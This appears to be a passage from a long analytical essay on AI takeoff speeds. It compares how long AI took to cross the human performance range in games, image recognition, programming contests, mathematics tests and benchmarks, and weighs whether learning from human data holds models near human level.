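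Better knowledge of why people differ could still help. AI Impacts suggests that if people became much smarter just by using more energy to think, this would be evidence that making an AI bigger improves it a lot. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new improvements to the brain's architecture, that would suggest such improvements aren't too hard to find.

In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that mutations may explain why humans differ, but he thinks they leave a puzzle unsolved. Computers spent decades within the human range in chess, even though an average person seems so far above a mouse that the remaining distance to Einstein should be trivial by comparison, however many mutations people carry.

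One explanation Alexander considers is that people do some tasks with badly suited equipment. He imagines a child whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft, a game about building things out of blocks. She needs a calculator for her homework, so she builds a very slow one inside the game. A bad chess player might be using a powerful brain in much the same way, in which case the worst human chess would be about as bad as chess can get. This explains chess and mental arithmetic quite well. But human brains ought to be well suited to steering around objects, and Alexander noticed that self-driving cars, as of 2017, also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers.

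He also considers whether AI's uneven abilities are the explanation. He believes the unevenness is real, but finds it odd that the average so often lands inside the human range. It seems to him that all the data would fit if humans were so far beyond other animals that even small differences between humans were enormous on an animal scale. He finds this explanation shocking, but can't think of a better one.

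### From chimpanzees to humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent given that animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes how people use this as evidence for sudden AI progress. They argue that our ancestors were no more capable than chimps, yet a short time later, by geological standards, their descendants had language, science and control of the planet. If so few changes produced so much, AI might make a similar leap.

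The short time between ape and human is also evidence that human brains share a design, since there was even less time for one human's design to diverge from another's. Grace, answering a comment on her post, distinguishes the gap between species from the gap between people. The gap between the best chimp and the best human seems to come from improvements in design, so weak selection for intelligence would suggest that it's small. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein can come from faults in a single design, so it could be large even if the species evolved quickly.

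*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes Christiano's reply to the chimp argument. He argues that the abilities that give humans such a huge advantage, such as making technology and accumulating culture, had little to do with the problems a chimp faced. Evolution could therefore go millions of years without selecting for simple changes that would have made chimps much better at these things. AI companies, by contrast, test every new model on useful work and would keep a simple change that helped. On this view, the AI equivalent of a chimp would already be worth a lot of money, and progress from there would look gradual.

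A comment on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)* argues that there must have been simple changes that made chimps better at accumulating culture, because otherwise humans probably wouldn't have evolved. The crux is whether AI developers would overlook changes like that. With so many people looking for improvements, they seem unlikely to miss an easy one for long. But they can only look for improvements in abilities they know how to test, and exam questions might not test the abilities needed to run a laboratory.

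Brain size is another reason to doubt that human intelligence came from a clever evolutionary trick. The human brain looks much like an enlarged primate brain. Alexander's post gives volumes of 275 to 500 cubic centimetres for chimps and 1,050 to 1,500 for a sample of 46 men, so the human brain is about three times as big. If size explains most of the gap in intelligence, AI developers may have no secret to discover. They already make their systems bigger each year and see how each increase affects them.

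This also suggests that adding resources can increase intelligence, which would make a slow takeoff less likely. Alexander compares intelligence with the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made bigger just by adding hydrogen. He also compares it with whales, which evolved from a horse-like ancestor in a couple of million years once there was a way of life in which enormous animals could thrive. Two subspecies of blue whale now differ in absolute size by more than a bacterium and an elephant do. An AI could therefore cross even a very wide human range quickly, if its developers only had to keep adding hardware. Alexander points out that this hadn't been the experience of people working on chess programs or self-driving cars.

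He also uses brain size to estimate how wide the human range is. The largest and smallest brains among the 46 men differ by 450 cubic centimetres, which he considers about the same as the difference between the smallest and a chimp's. That comparison is slightly generous, because by his own figures the smallest man's brain is 550 to 775 cubic centimetres bigger than a chimp's. The human spread is therefore 58% to 82% of the gap, which is still far wider than in Yudkowsky's drawing. Volume is a very weak measure of intelligence, as Alexander says, but he expects it to understate the spread, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without shrinking it.

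The choice of scale also affects whether the step from mouse to chimp looks bigger than the step from chimp to human. The encephalization quotient, which adjusts brain size for body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimps and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimp is bigger as a ratio (fivefold versus threefold), but the step from chimp to human is bigger as a difference (5 versus 2). Alexander doesn't know which measure to use, and there doesn't seem to be a biological basis for choosing.

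His imaginary "Zoological IQ" shows why it matters. A mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, the average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI takes five years to reach the chimp's score and gains points at a steady rate, it needs another seven and a half years to reach the village idiot, then more than 37 to reach Einstein. If, with the same scores, AI instead doubles its score every five years after reaching the chimp, it needs under seven years to reach the village idiot and another ten to reach Einstein.

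Another reply to the chimp argument is that much of the gap between modern humans and chimps comes from accumulated culture, not just from better brains. A modern human has language, schools and thousands of years of other people's discoveries, and a chimp has almost none of this. People had roughly modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed. An individual brain has to be able to absorb culture but doesn't have to invent it. On this account, a fairly small improvement in learning from others could have started a process that produced most of the remaining gap.

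This weakens the comparison with AI. Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* rejects one version of it. In that version, evolution slowly built human brains, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could have added them, and training might likewise build something inside an AI that learns much faster than the training process itself. But human learning outran evolution largely because people could pass on through culture what genes couldn't carry. As with Bostrom's content overhang, language models have already had much of this benefit from their training, and they can't get the same jump from it again.

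The cultural explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct than it seems. Children today are far better than chimps at learning from other people, but *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against concluding that this ability is what first set humans apart. Human genes have been evolving for about ten thousand generations in surroundings that culture had already changed. Children may have evolved to be so good at learning from others because there was already a lot worth learning.

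## How long AI has taken to cross the human range

In the games that AI Impacts has tracked, programs reached beginner level early, then took decades to catch the champions. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if the human range were narrow and easy to cross. In that case, AI should take a long time to reach the level of a weak human and very little time to get from there to the best. Some crossings since 2012 have been much quicker, but their starting points are harder to identify than they seem.

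### Where the dates come from

Most of the older dates come from pages listed in AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* (2022). Each crossing time depends on two dates, and there is often little evidence for the first.

AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in English draughts, from about 1956 to 1994. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner-level play to about 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated his program on television. One sign that it played at that level is that IBM's stock reportedly rose fifteen points after the company showed the program to shareholders. In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion, although he didn't win that title until 1966. The end date is 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley. Tinsley then withdrew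 because he had pancreatic cancer, so Chinook became champion without having outplayed him. Counting from the Nealey game instead gives about 32 years.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go wiki for the start date, because early programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. These guesses suggest that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. The date when programs passed the best humans is much more certain. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, won all three games against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Three games are weak evidence, but a version that DeepMind revealed that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, or odds of about 8 to 1. In the Elo formula, odds multiply from one opponent to the next, so the October version would be the favorite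 against Ke Jie as long as the May version could win more than 11% of its games against him.

StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, starts the crossing in 1998, when the game came out, because people who write programs to play StarCraft told him that such programs could beat a recent learner from the beginning. He ends it in December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings. AI therefore took about 20 years to reach a high professional level, but this match didn't take it past the best human. How well AlphaStar ranks against humans also depends on how quickly it's allowed to give commands. The two dates come from different games, since AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a sequel released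 in 2010.

The human baselines for ImageNet are the most makeshift. The test gives five guesses at the category of a photograph. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020), five people tried it without training, taking as long as they had patience for. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The trained baseline is the 5.1% error rate, on 1,500 images, of the better of two annotators who had studied the categories. Among image-recognition systems, AlexNet passed the untrained median in 2012 with an error rate of 15.3%, and ResNet passed the trained baseline in 2015 with 4.5%.

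The difference between ResNet and the annotator is about what chance could produce in a sample of 1,500. Neither of the first two people to practice the task seriously is likely to have been the best in the world at it, either. The choice of start date matters less, because starting from the weakest of the five untrained people instead of the median would add less than two years. The best entry in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%, slightly worse than that person's.

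| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | Samuel's program, about 1956 | Chinook, 1994 | about 38 | AI Impacts |
| Chess | Bernstein's program, 1957 | Rybka, 2006 | about 49 | AI Impacts |
| Go | beginner level, before 1987 | AlphaGo, 2017 | over 30 | Grace |
| StarCraft | beginner level, 1998 | AlphaStar, 2018 (high professional) | about 20 | Korzekwa |
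| ImageNet | AlexNet, 2012 (untrained person) | ResNet, 2015 (trained person) | 3 | AI Impacts |

In draughts and Go, AI took less time to reach the bottom of the human range than to cross it. Draughts programs needed four or five years to get from the first attempt to beginner level, then about 38 to get from beginner to champion. Go programs needed at most 19 years for the first stage and over 30 for the second. StarCraft programs seem to have skipped the first stage. Only ImageNet fits Yudkowsky's drawing, since image recognition took at least 14 years to match an untrained person and then 3 years to cross the human range.

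One possible reason is that "untrained" means different things in these tasks. Someone new to ImageNet has spent a lifetime recognizing objects, so they are already quite good at it and mainly need to learn the names of many dog breeds. Someone new to Go has no comparable practice. If that's the explanation, we shouldn't expect one typical crossing time for all tasks. The forecast for a new task would depend on whether beginners already have relevant practice, and it isn't obvious whether they do in scientific research.

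The table also leaves out every task on which AI hasn't finished crossing the human range. If machines have been between the worst and best humans at a task for thirty years, the crossing has no end date, so the table can't include it. The average crossing time for all tasks is therefore likely longer than the table's average.

### Programming contests and the mathematical olympiad

Recent AI systems have moved through the human range faster than earlier ones. The clearest evidence comes from contests with many human competitors, because the results show where in the human range an AI falls.

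Codeforces is a website where programmers compete in timed contests and earn ratings similar to chess ratings. OpenAI reported a rating of 808 for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, which put it ahead of 11% of human competitors. Its o1 model reached 1673 that September, ahead of 89%. In December, OpenAI announced a rating of about 2700 for o3, ahead of more than 99%. The best human's rating was still over a thousand points higher. In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the main university programming contest, where the best student team solved 11.

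AI took more than three and a half years to get from the middle of the field in competitive programming to its result at the world finals. In early 2022, DeepMind's AlphaCode, which wrote enormous numbers of candidate programs and filtered them, was already placing around the middle in Codeforces contests. Counting from GPT-4o gives only 16 months, but GPT-4o wasn't the first AI to reach that level. AI reached the bottom of the human range even earlier than AlphaCode, since most adults can't program at all and the people on Codeforces do it for fun.

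This is still far quicker than in chess. But the end date is as uncertain as Deep Blue's, because it rests on a single contest, which was against student teams rather than the best programmers.

The International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils, also publishes every contestant's score. In 2024, DeepMind's systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They took up to three days to solve a single problem, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours, and people first had to translate the problems into a formal language. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a score of 35, just enough for gold, from systems that read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limits. The olympiad's own graders marked only Google's answers. Five contestants got a perfect score of 42 that year.

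The improvement was larger than seven extra points suggests, because the later systems worked under much stricter conditions. But even in 2025 they hadn't reached the top of the human range. We can't use contest scores to tell when AI passed the bottom of the range, because an ordinary adult would probably score zero, and an AI that earns even a few points is already better at this kind of mathematics than nearly everyone.

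### Tests that come with only a score

Two other tests have risen even more steeply, but neither comes with a measured range of human scores.

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a corrected set of 43. Epoch published the corrected set after a revision that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the early answers marked wrong may have been right.

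Errors on that scale can't alone explain a rise from 5% to nearly 100%, so AI got much better at these problems in 14 months. But that period doesn't show how long AI took to cross the human range, because most people would score zero on Tier 4, and an AI scoring 5% was already far above the median adult. It's also unclear where a specialist would score, since a mathematician who can solve the problems in one field may be unable to solve those in another.

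ARC-AGI-3 tests players on small, unfamiliar games without explaining the rules, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score at its launch in March 2026 was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, which the foundation treats as the fair basis for comparing models, and 99.9% on the same day on a different harness that uses features designed by OpenAI.

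| Test | Earlier AI result | Later AI result | What is known about humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | 808 (May 2024) | about 2700 (December 2024) | a rating for every regular competitor |
| Mathematical olympiad | 28 of 42 (2024) | 35 of 42 (2025) | a score for every contestant |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected set) | no measured range |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | people can solve every game |

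AI scores on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 both start near zero and then rise steeply. But the first FrontierMath scores were probably already higher than almost anybody could get, while the first ARC-AGI-3 score was below that of ordinary people. The phrase "from nothing to human level" therefore fits only the ARC-AGI-3 rise, and only roughly. ARC-AGI-3 was also new in 2026, so its first score doesn't show how long AI had been near zero at that sort of task.

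Test designers also choose a difficulty at which current AI fails. This makes the test useful for comparing new models, but the starting score then reflects the designers' choice at least as much as the history of AI. Fast progress on such a test is good evidence that AI is improving fast, but only weak evidence of how long AI took to cross the human range.

### Three clocks for Go

People have cited Go as evidence both that AI crosses the human range slowly and that it does so extremely fast. There are at least three ways to time the crossing in Go.

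The longest figure, over 30 years from beginner to champion, measures the progress made by everyone who worked on computer Go. It fits the definition of crossing time used here. Anyone who followed the field during those years could see the programs improve from hopeless to respectable.

Go AI took much less time to get from its first win against a professional to its first win against the best player. In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a low-ranked professional, by five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, by four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie. The interval is 5 months if Lee counts as the best human player, or 19 months if Ke does. MIRI describes Go AI as going "in the span of a year" from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. That's a fair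 description if a match means a series of games, since AlphaGo lost one game to Lee.

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind revealed in October 2017, crossed the human range in the shortest time. It started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. It had played about 4.9 million games in those three days, which would take a person playing one-hour games around the clock about 560 years. A version trained for 40 days won 89 games out of 100 against the version that had played Ke.

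Running AlphaGo Zero's finished training method took three days on many computers, but DeepMind's researchers had to find that method first, and they had already spent years on earlier versions of AlphaGo. Running the same program for another three days wouldn't necessarily have produced a much better system. The researchers might have needed a new idea, and nobody knows in advance how long that will take.

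The 5 to 19 month figures are the most relevant to takeoff because they start from roughly human level. If AI went from the level of a competent professional to well beyond the best human across most kinds of work in a year or so, institutions would have very little time to respond, even if AI had taken decades to reach the professional's level. The 30-year figure is more useful for predicting how much warning people would get before AI reached that level.

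However, Go may be unusual. In chess, after first beating a grandmaster in a tournament, machines took 9 years to beat the world champion in a match and 18 to pass the highest human rating. The equivalent interval in Go was at most a fifth as long, presumably in part because a rich company suddenly took an interest and brought new methods and much more hardware. Bostrom expected this sort of jump in effort once a system looked promising.

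The three-day figure would matter more in two situations. First, a developer might train a system from below human level to far above it in a single run, without releasing anything in between. Outsiders would not see the crossing, and the developer might also miss it if nobody tested the system during training. Second, AI might do the research that produces the training recipe, which AlphaGo Zero did not do because it only played Go. The years between training runs could then shrink too.

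### The dispute over MIRI's claim

In 2025, these different ways of timing progress led to an argument between MIRI and two researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. MIRI's essay *The Problem* claims that AI "vastly outstrips any human's ability" at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, "or very soon afterwards". MIRI adds that this pattern is so common it barely needs mentioning.

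Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood asked for a citation for the claim. He thought it was false for Go, chess, mathematics, writing essays, writing code, recognizing whether a picture contains a dog and buying things on the internet. He said it would be mostly true for Go if playing "at all" meant being able to beat one of the top thousand professionals, but he thought that definition was very selective and Go was unusual. He also doubted that "very soon" was supposed to mean within ten years.

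A reply from MIRI's side conceded that the sentence was hyperbole. It put the time at about 8 years for Go, counting from the better programs of 2009, and about 40 for chess, which it called an outlier. But it defended a version of the claim for narrowly defined tasks. For example, if a job requires detecting dogs with an error rate below 10%, AlexNet can't do it at all. A few years later a system can, and because it is immediately faster and cheaper than a person and never gets bored, employers go straight from needing a human to having no reason to use one.

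This description makes the crossing short by starting it near the top of the human range, though it is a reasonable account of how a buyer experiences automation. AlexNet was already better than the median untrained person, so on the usual definition it could do the task. The example also counts speed and cost, which don't measure how fast computers become more accurate. Computers are often faster and cheaper than people as soon as they're accurate enough.

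The reply suggested saying instead that once AI can compete with human professionals at a task, people usually can't keep up for more than a handful of years. Greenblatt found this reasonable. The new wording fits Go well and is too strong for chess, but it's much closer to the historical record than the original. He didn't think the correction affected MIRI's point that people underestimate how much room there is above human ability. He objected to the original sentence because it was false and supported a faster takeoff.

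Buck Shlegeris, also of Redwood, thought the new wording made it much more complicated to argue that AI would take over. If AI stays at about human level for several years, then by the time superintelligence arrives, everyone will know that AI is a huge deal, and safety researchers will have had years to work with human-level systems. He compared MIRI's essay to a warning that America will be invaded on the east coast, written by someone who doesn't know which coast it will be. Even if the recommended defense is the same for either coast, readers can't judge a warning that describes the wrong invasion.

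One of the essay's editors answered that it wasn't clear the other coast would be any better, and that the intended readers didn't know the geography. Yudkowsky raised the familiar objection that practice on weak systems might not carry over to dangerous ones. He compared the problem to a city with a growing dragon, which has to get its safety plan right before the dragon is strong enough to burn the city down, whether that takes a day or a decade.

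Yudkowsky's reply is about whether extra years would save anyone, so it doesn't answer Greenblatt's complaint. The historical claim is false as written, since the interval was decades on most of the tasks in the table. Several people on MIRI's side agreed that the sentence was exaggerated, and one said the exchange had strengthened the case for rewriting it. As of July 2026, the version on MIRI's website still had the original wording. Two nearby claims are milder there than in the version MIRI posted for discussion in 2025. For example, AlphaGo Zero is now described as "more capable" than any human rather than "vastly more capable".

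### What Yudkowsky conceded

Also in 2025, someone on Twitter wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism".

In his defense, he said that he had won a bet about AI and the mathematical olympiad against people who expected slower progress, and that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He added that AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1.

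These last two remarks are hard to fit together. GPT-4o and o1 both came out in 2024, so if the crossing started with them, it had lasted about a year when he wrote, or less than 2% of the 75 years. If it had lasted five years, it started in about 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. Either way, the figure covers only the time up to 2025, and the full crossing would take longer because AI hadn't yet caught up with Einstein.

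Still, if AI does take five to ten years to cross the human range, the drawing was right about proportions, because AI would have needed about 70 years to reach the village idiot and a small fraction of that to go the rest of the way. But the prediction that people attached to the drawing was wrong, since five years is much longer than Bostrom's few moments or Yudkowsky's weeks or hours. In five years, companies can release a series of models, each a bit better than the last, to hundreds of millions of users.

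Counting in years also makes the drawing look more accurate than it is. For most of AI's history, the field was small and had little computing power by current standards. Developers have almost certainly used more computing power since 2020 than everyone used for AI in the previous seventy years. The premise that effort tracks distance calls for measuring distance by the resources needed to cover it. By that measure, the stretch from village idiot to Einstein could easily be longer than the stretch before it.

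People then disagreed about what he had conceded. Some readers had always taken the drawing to be about the huge space above Einstein, and didn't see how recent AI progress was relevant to that. One critic, who had at first welcomed the concession as overdue, accepted this and withdrew his criticism as sloppy. Yudkowsky told him there was no need. He confirmed that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He hadn't thought either of them was discussing the space above Einstein, which he still believed was large.

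Others thought that he had conceded too early. They argued that language models could barely reason until late 2024, and that less than a year later two of them had reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad. If models surpassed Einstein within a couple of years, the drawing would look very good. Another defense was that language models use an enormous stock of knowledge to make up for not being very smart, or that they reached roughly human level quickly by imitating human writing and then slowed down. In either case, their slow progress wouldn't show how long a different kind of AI would take. But this defense also makes every system built so far irrelevant as a test of the drawing.

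A better reason to doubt that the crossing has been measured is that in 2025 AI often couldn't do a whole job as reliably as the least capable person paid to do it, even though it could beat most people at many of the job's separate tasks. One participant in the discussion suspected this was true of many professions, with therapy and tutoring as likely exceptions. By that standard, AI hadn't yet reached the village-idiot level in most professions, so the crossing Yudkowsky was asked about hadn't started.

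## Whether learning from human data keeps AI near human level

Language models may be crossing the human range slowly because of how developers train them, as some of Yudkowsky's defenders argued. If so, the time they take would depend mostly on the supply of good training data, not on the distance between the village idiot and Einstein.

### How the ceiling would work

During the 2025 argument over Yudkowsky's concession, one participant described the mechanism roughly like this:

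1. A language model starts out producing gibberish and learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human text. The internet is full of writing by ordinary people, so a single training run takes the model to roughly their level.
2. To get further, it needs examples of expert work. These are scarce, and collecting them is much harder than copying the internet.
3. Developers therefore have to pay for better data or invent new training methods, and each further improvement takes human research instead of just more computing power.

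On this account, AI progress slows once models reach the level of the people who wrote their training text. If everybody online wrote like Einstein, models would presumably improve quickly to Einstein's level and then stall. Other kinds of AI that learn by example have the same problem. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how a system that imitates an imperfect expert tends to copy the expert's mistakes too.

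Language models may rely on broad knowledge to make up for mediocre reasoning. That could also slow AI's progress through the human range, provided that extra knowledge improves performance less than extra intelligence does. The main evidence for this reliance is that people learn from far fewer examples than AI does. For instance, a person improves much more from a thousand games of chess than a game-playing AI does.

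That comparison isn't quite fair, because an AI can play practice games so easily that researchers have had little reason to use fewer of them. Game-playing networks are also perhaps a thousand or more times smaller than a human brain, and bigger networks learn more from each example. Knowledge and reasoning may not be separate either, since knowing many ways to solve problems is a large part of what people mean by intelligence.

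Even if the data explanation is right about language models, it can't explain the older crossings. Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range, and a shortage of expert examples didn't hold them back, because for most of that time they relied on searching through possible moves rather than on imitating people.

### Predicting people and imitating them

Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists 8,051, followed by its prime factors, 83 and 97. The writer only had to multiply the two primes, but a model predicting the page from left to right has to factor 8,051. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method can factor their product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

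The same is true of less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, so predicting it well requires knowing something the scientists had to find out by experiment. People also spend days polishing text that a model has to predict one quick step at a time.

Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after a model has matched the people who wrote its data. Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. A critic replied that the comparison means little without specifying how well the task must be done. Predicting text perfectly is much harder than being a typical human, but predicting it passably may not be. Yudkowsky then endorsed a weaker claim, that human ability isn't enough to do the prediction task as well as possible. This is true of almost any task, including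 calculating the digits of pi.

The milder claim is enough to rule out a hard cap at human level. But it's about what training rewards, and a model may never learn a skill that training would reward. For example, Yudkowsky didn't expect language models to factor large numbers.

A model can also predict well without performing well. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who can guess which mistakes you'll make and can therefore play you convincingly. She isn't as error-prone as you are, but the audience sees only your mistakes as long as she stays in character. Similarly, a perfect predictor of bad chess players will play bad chess if its users only ask it for the next move.

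### Beating every player in the training data

Changing how a model picks its moves can help. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human games from the chess website Lichess. They limited the players' ratings to 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models saw only the text of the moves and the result, without a board or the rules. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

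The important setting was temperature, which controls how closely a model's choices follow the probabilities it has learned. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and 15% choose each of four blunders. At temperature 1, the model copies these frequencies. At temperature 0.5, it squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, which raises the best move's probability to 64%. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the best move, which amounts to taking a majority vote among the players.

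At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives the first model's rating as about 1450. That lower figure is still 450 points above the best players the model learned from, which by the usual rating formula means scoring about 93% against them.

The method needs at least two things to work:

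- **A low temperature.** Zhang and colleagues prove that, if every player contributes equally, a perfect imitator at temperature 1 does only as well as its teachers do on average. It therefore can't beat the best of them.
- **Players who make different mistakes.** If 60% of players fall for the same trap, the majority vote falls for it every time.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't play better than those players. Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves are less varied, so a vote has fewer random mistakes to remove. Their measurements do show less variety in the stronger data, but they cover only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. Another possible explanation is that a small network that can't see the board can only reach about 1500, since none of the three models got far beyond that rating.

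The gains seem to come from fewer blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from about 23% to 30%. It improved the estimated chance of winning by an average of only about two percentage points, with much larger gains in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues say this isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

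### Combining what different people know

A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes two other ways a model can beat every teacher. The first is to learn each subject mainly from the people who know it. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test split evenly between the fields, each scores 60%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field, a model that copies them in those proportions scores 78%. If they write equally about both fields, the model scores 60%, the same as each of them.

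The other way is to combine facts when no single person knows them all. Abreu and colleagues tested all three methods by inventing a world of fictional people and places, creating simulated experts who each knew part of it, and training language models on what the experts wrote.

| Method | What the experts knew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 experts, each right about 20% of the facts | over 80% correct |
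| Learning from specialists | each expert right about 1% or 10% of the facts | nearly 100% correct with enough experts |
| Combining two experts' facts | each expert had only one of the two facts needed | 34% correct, against 20% for simple shortcuts |

Rewording the training text raised the last figure to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate fact raised it to over 60%. Models can therefore combine knowledge, but combining it was much harder for them than collecting it, even in a world described in simple sentences.

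This matters for the ceiling because a model could know more than any one human even if every fact it knew came from a human. It might also make discoveries by connecting fields that no single scientist has time to read. But Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery". A model that learned only in these ways would have no obvious way to invent a technique that wasn't already implicit in its data.

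More recent chess models suggest that what a model learns from matters a lot. Badanin (2026, *CHSM8*) trained a network of 210 million parameters (adjustable values) on about a billion games between players rated at least 1800. The network always plays the legal move it scores highest, without looking ahead, and it reached 1837 on a chess engine's rating scale. More training on games by players rated at least 2200 raised this only to 1890. Badanin also cites a network of 270 million parameters that learned from a chess engine's evaluations of moves and reached 2895 on Lichess, also without looking ahead.

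The two rating scales aren't comparable, but they would have to be extremely different to explain a thousand-point gap. The engine's evaluations also contain more information than a record of one human's moves. Still, a network of roughly the same size can evidently play far better than the human-trained one, so learning from human examples probably did limit the human-trained network.

### Learning without human examples

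Reinforcement learning partly avoids this limit. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Nobody has to show the model a good answer, so it can find methods that no human has used.

A model can learn from its own attempts only if some of them succeed. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, a thousand attempts will produce about ten successes for training to reinforce. If its chance is one in a million, a thousand attempts will almost certainly produce none. Human text therefore remains useful as a starting point, because it gets the model to the level where some attempts succeed.

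Self-play avoids even this problem. Two unskilled players can still play each other, and one of them usually wins, so they can learn from the first game onward. As they improve, each faces a stronger opponent. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players this way, without seeing a human game. But self-play requires rules that decide who won, and most useful work doesn't have such rules.

| Work | What can mark the answer | Main difficulty |
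|---|---|---|
| Chess and Go | the rules | almost none |
| Mathematics with a numerical answer | the known answer | bad reasoning can reach the right number |
| Formal proof | a proof-checking program | someone has to state the theorem correctly |
| Software | automatic tests | the tests miss some faults |
| Drug development | trials on patients | each trial can take years |
| Choosing what to research, or running a company | how things turn out | results come late and have many causes |

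A model could therefore quickly surpass humans in the first few rows while staying near the level of its human data in the last ones. The participant who proposed the ceiling thought reinforcement learning was a poor substitute for imitation, because it uses computing power less efficiently and produces less general skills. The most important question here is probably whether practice at marked problems improves judgement on unmarked ones, which can't be settled with evidence from chess.

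Reinforcement learning also makes the original dispute a bit dated. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay remarked that developers in 2024 were using so many other training methods that it was already an academic question what a model could learn from predicting human text alone.

### Looking for a bend in the data

If AI progress slows at human level, a broad measure of AI ability should rise steeply and then flatten. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, is a reasonable measure to check. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests) into one number per model, which allows comparisons over longer periods than any single test stays useful.

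Different models have taken different tests, so Epoch AI uses item response theory, a method that educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The expected score is:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope were 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty would score 73%, and one 30 points above would score 95%. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known results. Models that took several tests make it possible to link those tests together. Epoch AI fixes the scale, which has no maximum, by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

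| Models | Period | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Best available | before April 2024 | about 8 |
| Best available | April 2024 to December 2025 | about 15 |
| Best available | September 2024 to September 2026 | 14 |
| Best without reasoning training | since September 2024 | 6 |

Epoch AI warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain, but the best models' progress clearly didn't slow down. The index started rising almost twice as fast in 2024, the year Yudkowsky reckons AI reached the level of the village idiot. METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, also started growing faster that year.

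The bottom row fits the idea of a ceiling better. Epoch AI notes that the speed-up roughly coincided with more reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It reports that models without this training have improved by only 6 points a year since then. Gains from imitation may therefore have been slowing just as developers found another way to improve models. But the evidence is weak, because the drop from 8 to 6 points a year is small and developers presumably put their best efforts into reasoning models.

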